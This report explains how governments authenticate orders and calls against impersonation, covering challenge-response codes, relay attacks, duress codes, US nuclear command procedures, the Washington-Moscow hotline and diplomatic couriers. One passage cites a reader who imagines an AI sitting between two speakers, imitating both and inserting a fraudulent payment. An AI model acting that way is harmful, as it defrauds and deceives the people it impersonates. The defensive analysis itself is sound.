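A PIN reduces the danger from a stolen device. Anderson describes a hand-held calculator that banks and other employers issue. The user types in a seven-digit challenge and a four-digit PIN. The calculator encrypts all eleven digits with its stored key and displays the first seven digits of the result. An impostor has a one-in-ten-million chance of guessing them. Such devices have a good record against network intruders. The US Defense Department announced in 2007 that its access card had cut network intrusions by 46% in a year.

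The strongest devices keep a private key in a protected chip and use it to sign a challenge. The other side needs only the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. ScrambleID's *Deepfake resistant identity verification* puts this check at a few seconds, compared with 30 to 90 seconds for personal questions, but ScrambleID sells a product that does this.

### How many secrets a government needs

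If a whole government shares one secret, anyone who holds it can pose as anyone else. Giving every pair of officials its own secret avoids this, but the number of secrets grows quickly. Each of n officials needs a secret for each of the n − 1 others, and two officials share each secret, so the total is n(n − 1)/2. Fifty officials need 1,225 secrets and 500 need 124,750. When one of the 50 leaves, the remaining 49 each have to delete the secret they shared with that person.

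A central office that shares one secret with each person needs only 50 or 500. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2022) show how it can introduce two people who share nothing:

1. The minister asks the central office for a key to use with a provincial governor.
2. The office creates a key and sends the minister two encrypted copies, one that only she can open and one that only the governor can open.
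3. She opens hers and forwards the other to the governor.
4. They use the new key for a challenge and response.

One question in the slides is how the two parties can tell that the key is fresh. Each encrypted copy of the key needs to contain a date or a random number. Otherwise, an attacker who once stole an old key could resend the old copy.

An attacker who captures the central office obtains every secret and can pose as anyone to anyone. If the office is cut off, no two officials can start using a new key. When each pair of officials has its own secret, an attacker who steals one official's list can exploit only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, or 4%. One compromise is to give each pair among the dozen people who issue emergency orders its own secret, which takes 66 secrets, and to use the central office for everyone else.

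With public-key cryptography, each person needs only one pair of keys. A thief who copies a central directory of public keys can't use it to sign as somebody else, but an attacker who can change the directory can replace a minister's key with his own. Officials should therefore keep their own copies of the keys that matter most.

### Relay attacks, and tying the code to the order

An impostor can sometimes pass a challenge without knowing the secret, by getting the answer from the real person. This is a relay attack, and it takes two calls at the same time:

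1. The impostor rings an official in the minister's cloned voice and gives an order.
2. The official challenges him with "Charlie, Xray".
3. An accomplice has meanwhile rung the real minister in the official's cloned voice, and puts the same challenge to her.
4. She answers "India". The accomplice passes the answer on, and the impostor repeats it.

Both genuine people followed the procedure. A 15-second limit probably wouldn't stop the attack, since passing on one letter takes two or three seconds. Radio equipment can use a much shorter limit. Anderson calculates that if a correct reply arrives within 20 milliseconds, somebody with the key is within about 2,000 miles. People answer far too slowly for that kind of measurement.

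The best-known story of a relay attack may not be true. A South African air force officer told Anderson that Cuban jets crossed South Africa's air defences in the late 1980s by passing the defenders' radio challenges to a South African bomber over Angola and sending back the bomber's replies. A former official of South Africa's communications security agency disputed this, saying that the equipment did not yet use cryptography and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. Relay attacks are common in bank fraud, where a fake website passes the bank's challenge to the customer and the customer's answer to the bank.

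The remedy is to compute the code from the order itself:

code = F(secret key, challenge, names of both parties, full text of the order)

F is a function whose result nobody can predict without the key. Suppose the forged order is to withdraw the guard from parliament at 21:00. The official's device computes the code from that exact text. To get a matching code, the accomplice has to show the real minister the same text, and she can see that she gave no such order. If he shows her something harmless, her device produces a code for the harmless text, and the official's device rejects it. The same check stops an attacker who intercepts a genuine order and changes its wording.

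This works only if the minister reads what she approves, on a screen that the attacker doesn't control. Anderson describes a trick in which a pornography site asks visitors to sign a challenge as proof of age, but the challenge is really an order for gold coins. A device for confirming orders should therefore be used for nothing else.

The main drawback is the typing. Anderson's banks ask him to compute a code on only the last four digits of a new payee's account number, because many customers would make mistakes or give up if a payment took two minutes and dozens of digits. About one account number in 10,000 has the same last four digits, so a code could occasionally be valid for the wrong account. The code for an order should cover at least the action, place, time and unit.

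### CallShield, a check inside the sound of the call

CallShield automates a challenge and response during a phone call, with no internet connection and no numbers to read out. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CALLSHIELD*, describe a system in which two phones share a secret key from an earlier exchange:

1. The caller's phone hides a short start signal in the caller's speech.
2. The other phone replies with a challenge made of a 64-bit random number and a 64-bit session number.
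3. The caller's phone computes a 128-bit answer from the challenge and the key, and hides it in the speech.
4. The other phone computes the answer for itself, compares the two and sends a confirmation.

A neural network hides 25 bits of data a second by changing the sound very slightly. Telephone sound is noisy, so the system adds error-correcting bits, which lengthen the challenge and the answer from 128 to 511 bits each. Those two messages alone take about 41 seconds. The whole check takes 54.8 seconds if it works the first time, 63 on average and 105.9 in the slowest run.

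The researchers tested the check using recordings of real American telephone conversations and a simulated phone line. On clean audio, it succeeded 86% of the time on the first attempt and 99.2% with retries. With common kinds of distortion, it still succeeded at least 95% of the time with retries. No attacker without the key passed the check. Many first-attempt failures came during silence or long, low vowels, so the check works best while both people keep talking.

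Live networks may give worse results than the simulation. At these rates, about one genuine call in seven fails the check at first, so an official should treat a failed check as a reason to call back, not as proof of a forgery.

The paper also assumes that the attacker can't control the telephone company or break into a call in progress. The answer covers the random number and the session number but none of the spoken words, so an attacker who could break in might let the check finish and then change the order. One of Schneier's readers imagined an AI that sits between two genuine speakers, imitates both and inserts a fraudulent payment into their conversation.

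### Duress codes

A correct code doesn't show that the person who gave it was free to refuse. A duress code is an agreed signal that a person can use to show secretly that he is speaking under threat. The minister might have a second word, "almond", to say instead of "walnut". When the minister says "almond", the official answers "harbour" as usual, says the order will take 20 minutes to carry out, and alerts the security service without acting on the order.

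The official's reaction has to sound the same for both words, because the person making the threat may be listening. Similarly, a duress PIN should make a device produce a normal-looking code that raises an alarm only at the other end. Anderson had warned that a robber who takes a bank card at knifepoint could use the bank's calculator to check the PIN the victim gives him, and reports that this now happens.

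A fixed duress word fails if the attacker has overheard the ordinary code word and insists on hearing it. With one-time codes, the parties can agree on a rule for signalling duress, such as adding one to the last digit, so that "730926" becomes "730927". An attacker who has recorded earlier calls then has nothing to compare the code with. However, a slip of the tongue can signal duress by mistake.

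A missing duress signal is only weak evidence that the sender is safe. A frightened person may forget the signal or decide not to risk it, and an insider may have told the attacker about it. Organisations have good reason to keep duress codes secret, but this makes it hard to know how often they work.

### How the United States authenticates nuclear orders

The American system for nuclear orders is the most developed case described in public. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs it from documents and from interviews with former officials, though some details are only reported and not confirmed:

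1. The president speaks to a command centre, normally the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.
2. He proves his identity with a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit". An NSA machine reportedly generates the code daily.
3. The centre turns his decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. This can take as little as one minute.
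4. Launch crews receive the message within seconds. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its code with the one in the message.
5. Land-based missiles could fire about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarines about 15 minutes after.

The command centre authenticates the president, while the crews authenticate only the message, so they depend on the centre having verified the president properly. The president's card doesn't contain launch codes, contrary to popular belief. The unlocking codes are sent inside the order, so a forger who copied only its format could not launch anything.

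The code on the card verifies only that the caller is the president. Other people have to ask whether the order is lawful, whether the warning behind it is accurate, and whether he is thinking clearly and speaking freely. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that his first step, if the president called without an evident crisis, would be to ask his own operations centre why. Military personnel must refuse an illegal order, but the president doesn't need anybody's approval. In a memorandum cited by the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the chairman would join the conference that authenticates the order and make sure the president was fully informed, but was not in the chain of command.

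There is time for such questions if the president starts the conversation. But if missiles seem to be on their way, experts estimate he has less than ten minutes to decide. Further down the chain of command, individual refusals may change little. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would fire even if all six officers in the other three crews refused.

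### How codes fail in use

Even presidents have lost their codes. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his for months. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with his code card inside, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin.

If an office accepts other proof when someone has lost or forgotten a code, an attacker can exploit that alternative. Personal questions are a poor substitute because the answers may be online or in a stolen file. A callback is better. The office should also cancel a lost code at once.

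A code sent by message stays in the chat history, where anyone who later takes over the account can read it. Delivering the code by hand avoids this. The impostors in the FBI's warnings asked their victims for login codes, and an official who is used to reading six-digit codes from an authenticator app to callers may read out a login code by mistake. Using a separate app or device to confirm identity makes that mistake less likely.

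Codes that never change become known to more and more people, including former staff. Anderson found the same weakness in Volkswagen group models, which had used fixed master keys for millions of cars at a time. An office should replace a spoken code word after each use on an open line, and replace every shared code when someone who knew it leaves.

The hardest failure to prevent is staff waiving the code for a superior. One of Schneier's readers sketched a conversation in which someone pleads for help, is asked for the code, and replies, "But it's an emergency!" As with callbacks, a standing rule helps, especially if the minister has signed it and gives her own code without being asked. Drills that include her also help.

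### Which attackers codes stop, and how long they take

Any of these codes normally stops an attacker who can only forge content. They also stop one who holds a real account or number, unless the secret is stored in that account or on a stolen phone. Whether they stop an attacker who controls the network depends on the type of code. The times below are estimates, except for CallShield's.

| Code | Time during the call | If the attacker listens | If the attacker relays or alters messages |
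|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken word | 5–10 seconds | He can reuse it | Fails |
| One-time list | 15–30 seconds | He learns only a used code | He can attach an intercepted code to another order |
| Challenge-and-response table | 15–30 seconds | He learns one entry per exchange | He can relay the challenge |
| Sealed card | 1–2 minutes | He learns only a used code | He can attach an intercepted code to another order |
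| Rotating six digits | 10–20 seconds | The code expires within about 30 seconds | He can relay the code |
| CallShield | 63 seconds on average | He learns nothing reusable | Outside the paper's assumptions |
| Code computed from the order | 1–2 minutes | He learns nothing reusable | The code no longer matches |

Codes can't stop an attacker who controls the network from blocking every message. An insider who helps the attacker can defeat all the codes if they can read the list or use the minister's device. A second code from an official in another office helps for the same reason as a second callback, but it roughly doubles the time if the two people answer one after the other.

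Codes can serve many more people at once than a callback desk can, because each official checks their own caller. Five hundred officials can run checks at the same time, provided they all received their codes before the crisis.

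## Hotlines between known offices

A hotline is a permanent, dedicated link between known offices, which test it in normal times and reserve it for urgent messages. Officials can use it to verify that a message came from a particular office, whereas a code verifies a single caller, because only someone with the equipment and keys in a guarded room can send a message that decrypts properly at the other end. An official who gets a suspicious call, supposedly from a foreign leader, can use the hotline to ask whether the leader really called.

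### How a hotline identifies the sender

The best-documented hotline links Washington and Moscow. Its American terminals are in the Pentagon, the White House and a backup command centre inside Raven Rock Mountain. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed history on a specialist blog, six two-person teams, each led by an officer who translates Russian, staff the Pentagon terminal in eight-hour shifts. When a real message arrives, the team locks the doors and reports directly to the president.

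Outgoing messages need the president's explicit approval, and a 1985 directive requires two people to take part in releasing them. Someone with a perfect copy of the president's voice can't speak over this link, but could phone the operators and try to approve a false message. The approval therefore needs its own check, such as a code.

Encryption ties each message to a terminal. The first machines combined the text with random characters from a one-time tape. The receiving machine needed an identical tape, and operators destroyed each tape after use. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, each country made its own tapes and sent them by courier to its embassy in the other capital, which delivered them to the terminal there. If a message decrypted into readable Russian, the sender almost certainly had the Soviet tape. Both sides used a Norwegian machine that anyone could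 buy, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods.

People who work along the route can't read the messages. Cryptolog (1983), the NSA's in-house journal, reported that the technicians at the satellite station in Maryland saw only scrambled signals.

One-time tapes keep a message secret, but they don't prevent all tampering. If m is the text, k the tape and ⊕ the operation that combines them, the line carries c = m ⊕ k. Applying ⊕ twice with the same value cancels that value out. An attacker who controls the line and correctly guesses m can therefore send c ⊕ m ⊕ m′, which equals m′ ⊕ k and decrypts as his own text m′. He could turn "HOLD" into "FIRE" without seeing the tape. A code computed from the full text, like the one for orders in the previous section, would expose the change.

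Washington sends a nonpolitical test message every even hour, and Moscow sends one every odd hour. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Pentagon once sent the rules of golf, which tested the Soviet translators well because Soviets didn't play the game. A successful test shows that the circuit works, the keys match and somebody competent is on duty. It also makes a broken line a less likely explanation if a question sent ten minutes later gets no answer.

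### From the Cuban crisis to secure email

During the Cuban missile crisis, the US and Soviet governments sent urgent letters through their embassies. On 26 October 1962, a messenger brought a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to the US embassy in Moscow at 9:43 a.m. Washington time. Staff needed more than eleven hours to translate, transmit and deliver it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The first part reached the State Department at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m. Before the White House had finished its reply, Moscow sent a second, tougher message.

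President John F. Kennedy and Chairman Khrushchev both resorted to public broadcasts as well as secret emissaries. On 28 October Kennedy answered a message he knew only from a broadcast, explaining in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) that the official text had not yet reached him. A broadcast from a state radio station is fast and fairly hard to fake, but it cannot carry a private offer.

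The two governments agreed on a direct link on 20 June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. Its teleprinters sent 66 words a minute, so a letter as long as Khrushchev's, about 3,000 words, would have taken about 45 minutes to send. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as backup. Cryptolog reports that a Finnish farmer, a bulldozer in Copenhagen and a fishing trawler each cut the cable, and that a fire in a Baltimore manhole interrupted it. The radio link took over each time.

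Satellite links entered service in 1978. In 1983, the Maryland station was out of action for only 35 minutes. Fax machines replaced the teleprinters in 1988. Since January 2008, the two sides have exchanged messages by email on a closed network, which runs over two satellite links and a fibre-optic cable. The operators coordinate in a separate chat. In October 2024, Russia said its emergency hotlines with the United States and NATO remained in place, according to a Reuters report cited in *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST).

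### One message, step by step

Moscow sent its first substantive message on the link when the Six-Day War broke out. The message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, then discovered that the line ended in the Pentagon, not the White House, and had to order an improvised extension.

Operators noted the time at almost every step. The U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times for a message of 6 June from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and the notes to *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) give them for the answer. All are in Washington time:

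1. 6:07 p.m.: Moscow sends the message.
2. 6:10: The Pentagon terminal receives it.
3. 6:12: The duty translator makes a first translation by reading through it.
4. 6:15: President Lyndon Johnson receives the message.
5. 6:17: A rough written translation is ready.
6. 6:29: Johnson meets his advisers. The official translation is ready at 6:38, nine minutes into the meeting, which lasts until 7:15.
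7. 7:45: Johnson approves a reply.
8. 8:23: The Pentagon terminal sends it.
9. 8:28: Moscow receives it.

The exchange took two hours and 21 minutes, but transmission took only eight of those minutes, so email can save little time. Most of the delay came from discussing and drafting the reply, and another 38 minutes passed between Johnson's approval and transmission. At the time, operators had to type the text on a teleprinter and punch it onto a paper tape, according to a 1963 news report reproduced by Dead Presidents Daily (2007).

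Delivery times for other messages that week varied. Johnson's reply on 5 June reached Moscow 12 minutes after he approved it, but a message he approved the next morning took 40 minutes. U.S. State Department records show that a Soviet message on 10 June reached him 17 minutes after Moscow sent it. One on 8 June took 43 minutes, and its official translation took another two hours, according to documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

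An office that wants to check a suspicious call can avoid most of this delay by asking a narrow question, such as "Did your president telephone ours at 21:40?" A duty officer can answer that from the call log if the government has authorised this in advance.

### Text or voice

The Washington-Moscow hotline carries written messages and has never been a telephone. Its designers chose text partly because it gives leaders time to think, whereas a telephone call pushes them to respond at once. Text also leaves a record, and since each side writes in its own language and the recipient translates, neither depends on an interpreter working at speed.

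Security was another reason. The historian Bernd Greiner told DW's *Ukraine war* that the telex, unlike a telephone, could not be tapped. More precisely, a tap would have produced only unreadable characters. In the 1960s governments could hardly encrypt speech well enough for such calls, and the better methods of the 1970s were national secrets.

A written message doesn't convey tone or hesitation, and the recipient can't interrupt it with a question. It also lacks a familiar voice, which used to be some evidence of who was speaking but is weak evidence now that software can clone voices. Software can also imitate a leader's prose, so text is no harder to forge than speech, but people don't expect the wording to prove who sent it. Two operators can compare a written message with the approved version line by line, and a device can compute a code from it.

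A message on the link doesn't show who wrote it, either. The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, drafted Johnson's first reply by hand, and an aide revised it. Moscow could infer that the president's office had sent the text, but not that Johnson had chosen the words or was free to refuse to send them. A duress code could help reveal coercion, and it is easier to hide in a written text than in a tense conversation.

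The presidents also have a separate voice link, which dates from 1990. They normally schedule calls so that interpreters can attend. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin held the first video call on it on 7 December 2021, according to Crypto Museum. On such a link, the encryption and the rooms identify the caller, and seeing the caller's face adds little. In a crisis, it is sensible to send a text first, discuss it by voice if necessary, and then write down anything the leaders agree.

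### Lines for routine notices and for commanders

Leaders rarely need a hotline, but armies do things every week that could alarm a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened their own link on 1 April 1988. The link now carries secure email and a chat for the operators. The State Department runs the American centre. The network later grew to include Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

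The centres exchange messages daily, Steins writes, and such links can carry notices of missile tests. If a government receives a notice before a test, its own radar can confirm the time and place. Frequent use also keeps staff in practice. However, New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, has expired, so the centres have fewer notices to exchange.

The heads of military operations in India and Pakistan have a telephone line set up after the countries' 1971 war. For decades it was "noisy and unreliable with frequent breakdowns", according to a description quoted in *To the Point of Failure*, another IST report (Walker and Wehsener, 2022).

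The two officers spoke during the four-day conflict of May 2025. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced that the Pakistani officer had called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, and that they had agreed to stop all fire from 5 p.m. That left 85 minutes to pass the order down to the troops. Within hours, India accused Pakistan of violations, which Pakistan denied. Officials could use the call to establish who had made the promise, but they needed evidence from the front to tell whether both armies were keeping it.

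### Unanswered and misread messages

A working hotline is useless if the other side won't answer it. After a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. China's defence ministry later said the US action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. US officials had complained for years that their Chinese counterparts did not answer their calls.

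The scholar Tong Zhao, whom Walker and Wehsener cite, thinks Chinese officials fear an adversary could use such channels to spread disinformation. If he is right, better authentication won't solve the problem, because those officials doubt what the Americans tell them, not who is calling. Steins puts more weight on political advantage, pointing to a Chinese working paper that supports better communication only once broader security conditions improve.

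Silence can also be accidental. On 11 September 2001, Putin, worried about the raised alert level of US nuclear forces, tried to reach President George W. Bush. The White House was struggling to reach Bush aboard Air Force One, so it couldn't connect them.

A hotline can fail even when the other side answers, as the line between US and Russian forces in Syria did. The two militaries set it up to keep their forces from colliding, and it worked well at first. According to Steins, Russia later began using it to make vague threats. In one case, he writes, Russia warned US forces to leave a position before an attack, and the US forces replied that they would stay. Russia misread US intentions and attacked anyway, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded.

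Steins relies on earlier accounts of the clash, which appears to be the battle near Khasham in February 2018. James Mattis, the US defence secretary at the time, gave a different account, telling the Senate that the Russian command had assured the Americans that the attackers were not its people. Many were Russian mercenaries. In either account, both sides knew whom they were talking to. Authentication could not show the Americans whether the assurance was true, or convince the Russians that US forces would fight.

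An office that receives an important claim over a hotline still needs to confirm it through an independent source. It can also reduce misreadings by asking the other side to restate the message in its own words. Taylor and Bean argue in *Close Calls* that official accounts of hotlines contain several competing ideas of what "communication" means. A commander who uses the line to coordinate and one who uses it to threaten may both think they are using it properly.

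### Proposals for stronger hotlines

Steins proposes that terminals check the sender's fingerprint, iris, face or voice. He rates iris scans as highly secure, with a low risk of misuse, and voiceprints as moderately secure, with a high risk of misuse, though these ratings are judgements rather than test results.

Leaders seldom sit at the hotline terminal, so a scanner there would identify the operator instead. That helps against an intruder, but an operator who has been deceived or bribed would still pass. To verify leaders, the scanner has to be on the device they use to approve the text, and that device should then sign the text with its own key. Rival governments may also refuse to share their leaders' biometric data or to trust each other's scanners. Each country could avoid both problems by checking its own people and sending only the signature. Even then, a scan can't show whether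 a leader is acting under threat.

Voiceprints should no longer be used to grant access. An attacker can easily find enough recordings of any national leader to clone the voice, and a cold or a bad line can cause a false rejection. Fingerprints and irises can also be copied, but an attacker usually has to get to the scanner to use the copy, whereas he can play a cloned voice over the telephone. At most, voice software could prompt operators to make an extra check when a voice does not match, but they should never skip a check because a voice matches.

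Steins also suggests preset codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected". These would be a simple way to save translation time and reduce ambiguity. Codes with opposite meanings should differ in several characters, so that one typing error can't change a reassuring message into an alarming one. However, a government can send a false code as easily as a false sentence, and a short list won't cover every situation.

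His third proposal, a voluntary norm of answering around the clock, would not have forced China to talk in 2023. It might be easier to keep a narrower promise that operators will acknowledge every message within, say, five minutes, without committing their government to a reply. The sender would then know that the message had arrived. Each government also has to decide who may answer when the leader is unavailable. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that speakers at an IST workshop in February 2026 made a similar point about delegating authority in advance.

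In an exercise at the workshop, four fictional nuclear powers lost their communications, beginning with damage to undersea cables. As more links failed, players found it harder to tell deliberate deception from technical faults. Some turned to social media and public addresses, which raised new doubts about credibility.

IST has proposed CATALINK, a network that would link the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. It would combine a simple messaging device with a mesh of radio and other links that can route messages around damaged parts, and it should keep working after a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse. The history of the Washington-Moscow cable supports having backup routes. But CATALINK is still only a design, and even a working network couldn't ensure that leaders answer. The nine nuclear-armed states also form 36 pairs, each of which would need keys that both sides trust.

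The cheapest proposals, from Walker and Wehsener, are regular maintenance, joint rehearsals, more trained operators and clear rules on who may send a message. They also want official devices to be as convenient as commercial ones. A hotline doesn't protect leaders who take calls on their own phones, and President Emmanuel Macron of France has used WhatsApp to communicate with foreign counterparts.

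### Lines inside a country

Some governments have similar lines between their own offices. The US president and the military command centres share a secure telephone system called the Defense Red Switch Network. France built a separate network, Rimbaud, to connect ministries with the prefects who represent the state in each department. Soviet leaders had a closed telephone exchange, the *vertushka*.

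The known failures resemble those of international hotlines. In 1961 a fault cut the link between the American air defence command, NORAD, and the bomber and missile headquarters. The headquarters lost contact with three early-warning sites and did not know whether an attack had begun. On 11 September 2001, NORAD asked three times for someone from the civil aviation authority to join a conference call. The person who joined about 15 minutes later knew nothing about emergency procedures and had no way to reach colleagues who understood them.

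For domestic hotlines, a government can connect a national duty office to each region, military command, major dam and public broadcaster. Fifty sites then need only 50 links. Each site needs its own cryptographic key, a fixed device in a permanently staffed room and at least one test per shift. The staff must also know which decisions they can confirm themselves.

Domestic lines are more exposed than international ones to a faction that seizes the national telephone operator, because it may be able to cut all of them. If it also takes the central duty office, it can send false orders to every site. At least some pairs of regions therefore need a direct link that doesn't pass through the capital.

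### Which attackers hotlines stop, and why they serve few offices

A hotline stops an attacker who can only forge content, because he can't send messages over it. It also stops one who has stolen a minister's phone or email account, as long as operators don't accept approvals sent from either. Such attackers can still approach a leader by other routes, as Vovan and Lexus did.

An attacker who controls the network can't read a properly encrypted message, and can't alter a message unnoticed if it carries a code computed from the text. But the attacker can still block messages, so the offices need a second route that he doesn't control.

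Insiders are the most dangerous attackers. Under the two-person rule, one corrupt operator cannot send a false message alone, but a group that captures the whole room can send messages that look genuine. The 1971 annex to the agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allows only one terminal on each side to be connected at a time, and the White House terminal can lock out the other American terminals. This prevents two American offices from sending conflicting messages, but it also helps whoever controls the White House terminal.

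Staffing limits the number of hotlines. The Pentagon uses six teams of two to staff a single terminal, so 50 terminals at the same standard would need 600 people. In 1983 the Maryland satellite station alone employed about 20 workers and cost a million dollars a year to run. A domestic line without translators or satellites would cost much less, but it would still need someone on duty at all hours. Most governments can afford that for a few dozen offices at most, so a mayor or local police chief who receives a suspicious order will usually have to rely on a callback or a code.

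## Couriers and face-to-face meetings

A courier carries a message by hand from one office to another. This takes hours, but an attacker who controls the network cannot read or block the letter, and it can reach even a mayor or police chief who has no hotline. Officials who know each other can also meet in person, where they can recognise each other and ask questions.

### Sending a courier

If a ministry wants to send an order to a provincial governor and somebody may have taken control of the telephone network, the best courier is someone the governor already knows, such as an official who used to work in her province. The courier should also have no stake in the order. The ministry should list two or three such people for each province in advance, because the first choice may be ill or working for the attacker. The US State Department has a similar reserve. When no professional courier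 is available, it can send government employees who hold a Top Secret clearance and carry official papers, according to its inspector general's *Inspection of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's Diplomatic Courier Service* (2022).

If the governor has never met the courier, she can check:

- a credential sent separately, such as a sheet with the photographs and signatures of all approved couriers, which the ministry delivered before the crisis;
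- a matched token, such as half of a torn playing card whose other half she keeps in her safe;
- a numbered seal on the envelope, which she compares with a record she already holds.

The governor can't rely on a photograph of the courier emailed during the crisis, because an attacker who controls the network can replace it. The torn card proves only that the visitor holds the ministry's half, and the seal is evidence only about the envelope. The governor therefore needs at least one check on the courier and one on the envelope.

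Someone with the right skill may be able to lift and replace a seal, or copy it, so the order should also carry a code computed from its full text.

It is less obvious whether the courier should know the order's contents. If he does, he can notice a substitution, and he can repeat the order from memory if he has to destroy the letter, but a kidnapper can also force him to reveal it. He should probably know an order that will soon be public, such as an evacuation, but not a list of codes.

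The State Department's *Courier Duties* (2005) requires staff to invoice, label and seal every pouch and to list all the pouches on a form that also serves as a receipt. Under the department's older rules (1994), embassies should vary the route from the airport where possible and refuse other passengers who would endanger the pouches.

The governor signs a receipt with the time, the seal number and the number of packages, and the courier takes it back. If a telephone or radio link still works, she can acknowledge the order sooner by reading out a random word, such as "copper", that the ministry put inside the envelope, and the next code on her one-time list. The word shows that somebody has opened the envelope, and the code shows that this person also has the governor's list.

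The ministry should set a latest arrival time before the courier leaves. If he is late, the cause may only be a flat tyre, but the ministry should assume that someone else has the pouch, cancel any codes in it and send a second courier by another route. Any order he carries should state when it expires. Otherwise an attacker could detain him until an order to abandon a bridge, for example, had become dangerous to follow, and then let him deliver it with the seal intact.

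### Legal protection of couriers and bags

Couriers between a government and its embassies have strong legal protection under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961). The convention has been in force since 1964 and has 193 parties, according to the United Nations. Its main rules are:

- The host country may not open or detain a diplomatic bag. The bag can be any package that has visible external marks and contains only diplomatic documents or articles for official use.
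- The courier carries an official document that gives his status and the number of packages. The host country must protect him and may not arrest or detain him.
- A government can appoint a courier for a single trip. His immunity ends when he delivers the bag.
- The captain of a commercial aircraft can carry a bag but doesn't become a courier. The embassy may send someone to collect the bag directly from him.

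Article 40 extends the protection to countries the courier crosses on the way. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier* used one definition for the couriers of embassies, consulates and delegations to international organisations, but never became a treaty.

None of this covers a courier whom a ministry sends to its own governor. His safety depends on national law and on whoever controls the road. Even abroad, a host country can delay a courier without touching his bag. The State Department's Office of Inspector General reported that Thailand required two weeks of hotel quarantine after entry during the Covid pandemic.

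### What a professional service can carry

The US Diplomatic Courier Service had 104 authorised American staff positions for deliveries worldwide when the inspectors visited. In one recent year it moved 103,167 pouches weighing about 2,500 tonnes, according to *None Swifter Than These*, a history published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association. The pouches averaged about 24 kg each, so equipment, rather than letters, must make up much of the load. The US Congress's audit office had already found that bulky items strained the system (GAO, 1989).

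A courier protects a letter only on the journey, and a bugged typewriter or printer can reveal its contents before anyone seals the envelope. In 1984, security officers at the US embassy in Moscow discovered that electric typewriters contained devices that recorded every keystroke. According to AFSA, couriers then began carrying tested machines to every place where staff might handle sensitive information.

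The inspectors found that the service generally kept control of its classified pouches, but its instructions on reporting incidents contradicted one another, and couriers differed on how to apply them. Some couriers who temporarily lost sight of a pouch noted it in the travel system without filing a formal incident report. This weakens verification, because recipients can't judge how far to trust a seal unless they know whether the pouch was ever out of sight. A space on the receipt for recording such gaps would help.

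A service this small also has little spare capacity. In mid-March 2020 the service stopped its normal missions, and after that each delivery needed a special justification and approval from senior officials.

### Travel times, and why couriers should carry codes

If the governor's office is 240 km away, a car averaging 80 km/h takes three hours and a helicopter at 240 km/h takes one. The dispatch and checking times below are estimates.

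| Step | Car | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing the order and briefing the courier or crew | 30 min | 45 min |
| Outward journey | 3 h | 1 h |
| Checks at the governor's office | 15 min | 15 min |
| **Governor has a verified order after** | **3 h 45 min** | **2 h** |
| Return journey | 3 h | 1 h |
| **Ministry has the signed receipt after** | **6 h 45 min** | **3 h** |

If a governor doubts an order and sends a courier to check it, she has to wait for the courier to travel there and back. The two offices can shorten the wait by each sending someone to a halfway point. If the offices are 240 km apart by road, each person drives 120 km in 90 minutes, and both are home with an answer 3 hours and 45 minutes after the decision to meet. The offices have to choose the place before a crisis, because an attacker who overhears them choosing it can get there first.

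Even two hours is too long to wait for many decisions, so couriers are most useful when they deliver verification codes before an emergency. Suppose one courier leaves the ministry with sealed packets for ten district offices 40 km apart. Each stop takes 30 minutes of driving and 15 minutes for the handover, so the trip takes seven and a half hours. If each packet contains 200 one-time codes, officials can later make 2,000 checks of 15 to 30 seconds each. The delivery takes less than 14 seconds of the courier's time per check. He can also bring code lists for each of the 45 pairs of districts, so that they can verify one another if an adversary takes control of the ministry.

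But a courier who secretly copies the packets can impersonate the ministry to all ten offices. To prevent this, the ministry can split every code between two couriers who travel separately. For example, line 14 might be "461583" on one courier's list and "379443" on the other's. The office adds the two numbers digit by digit, keeps only the last digit of each sum, and gets the real code, "730926". If the ministry draws the first list at random, neither list alone contains any information about the code, so an attacker has to corrupt both couriers.

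### Iran's return to messengers

Iran's leaders resorted to couriers in 2026, during a war in which US and Israeli intelligence had obtained information from inside the government and used it to kill much of the senior leadership. Mojtaba Khamenei became supreme leader after a strike on 28 February killed his father and injured him, and he has stayed out of sight since. According to a New York Times report summarised by ETV Bharat, people write messages to him by hand and seal them in envelopes. A chain of couriers carries them by car and motorcycle on highways and back roads, and brings his answers back the same way.

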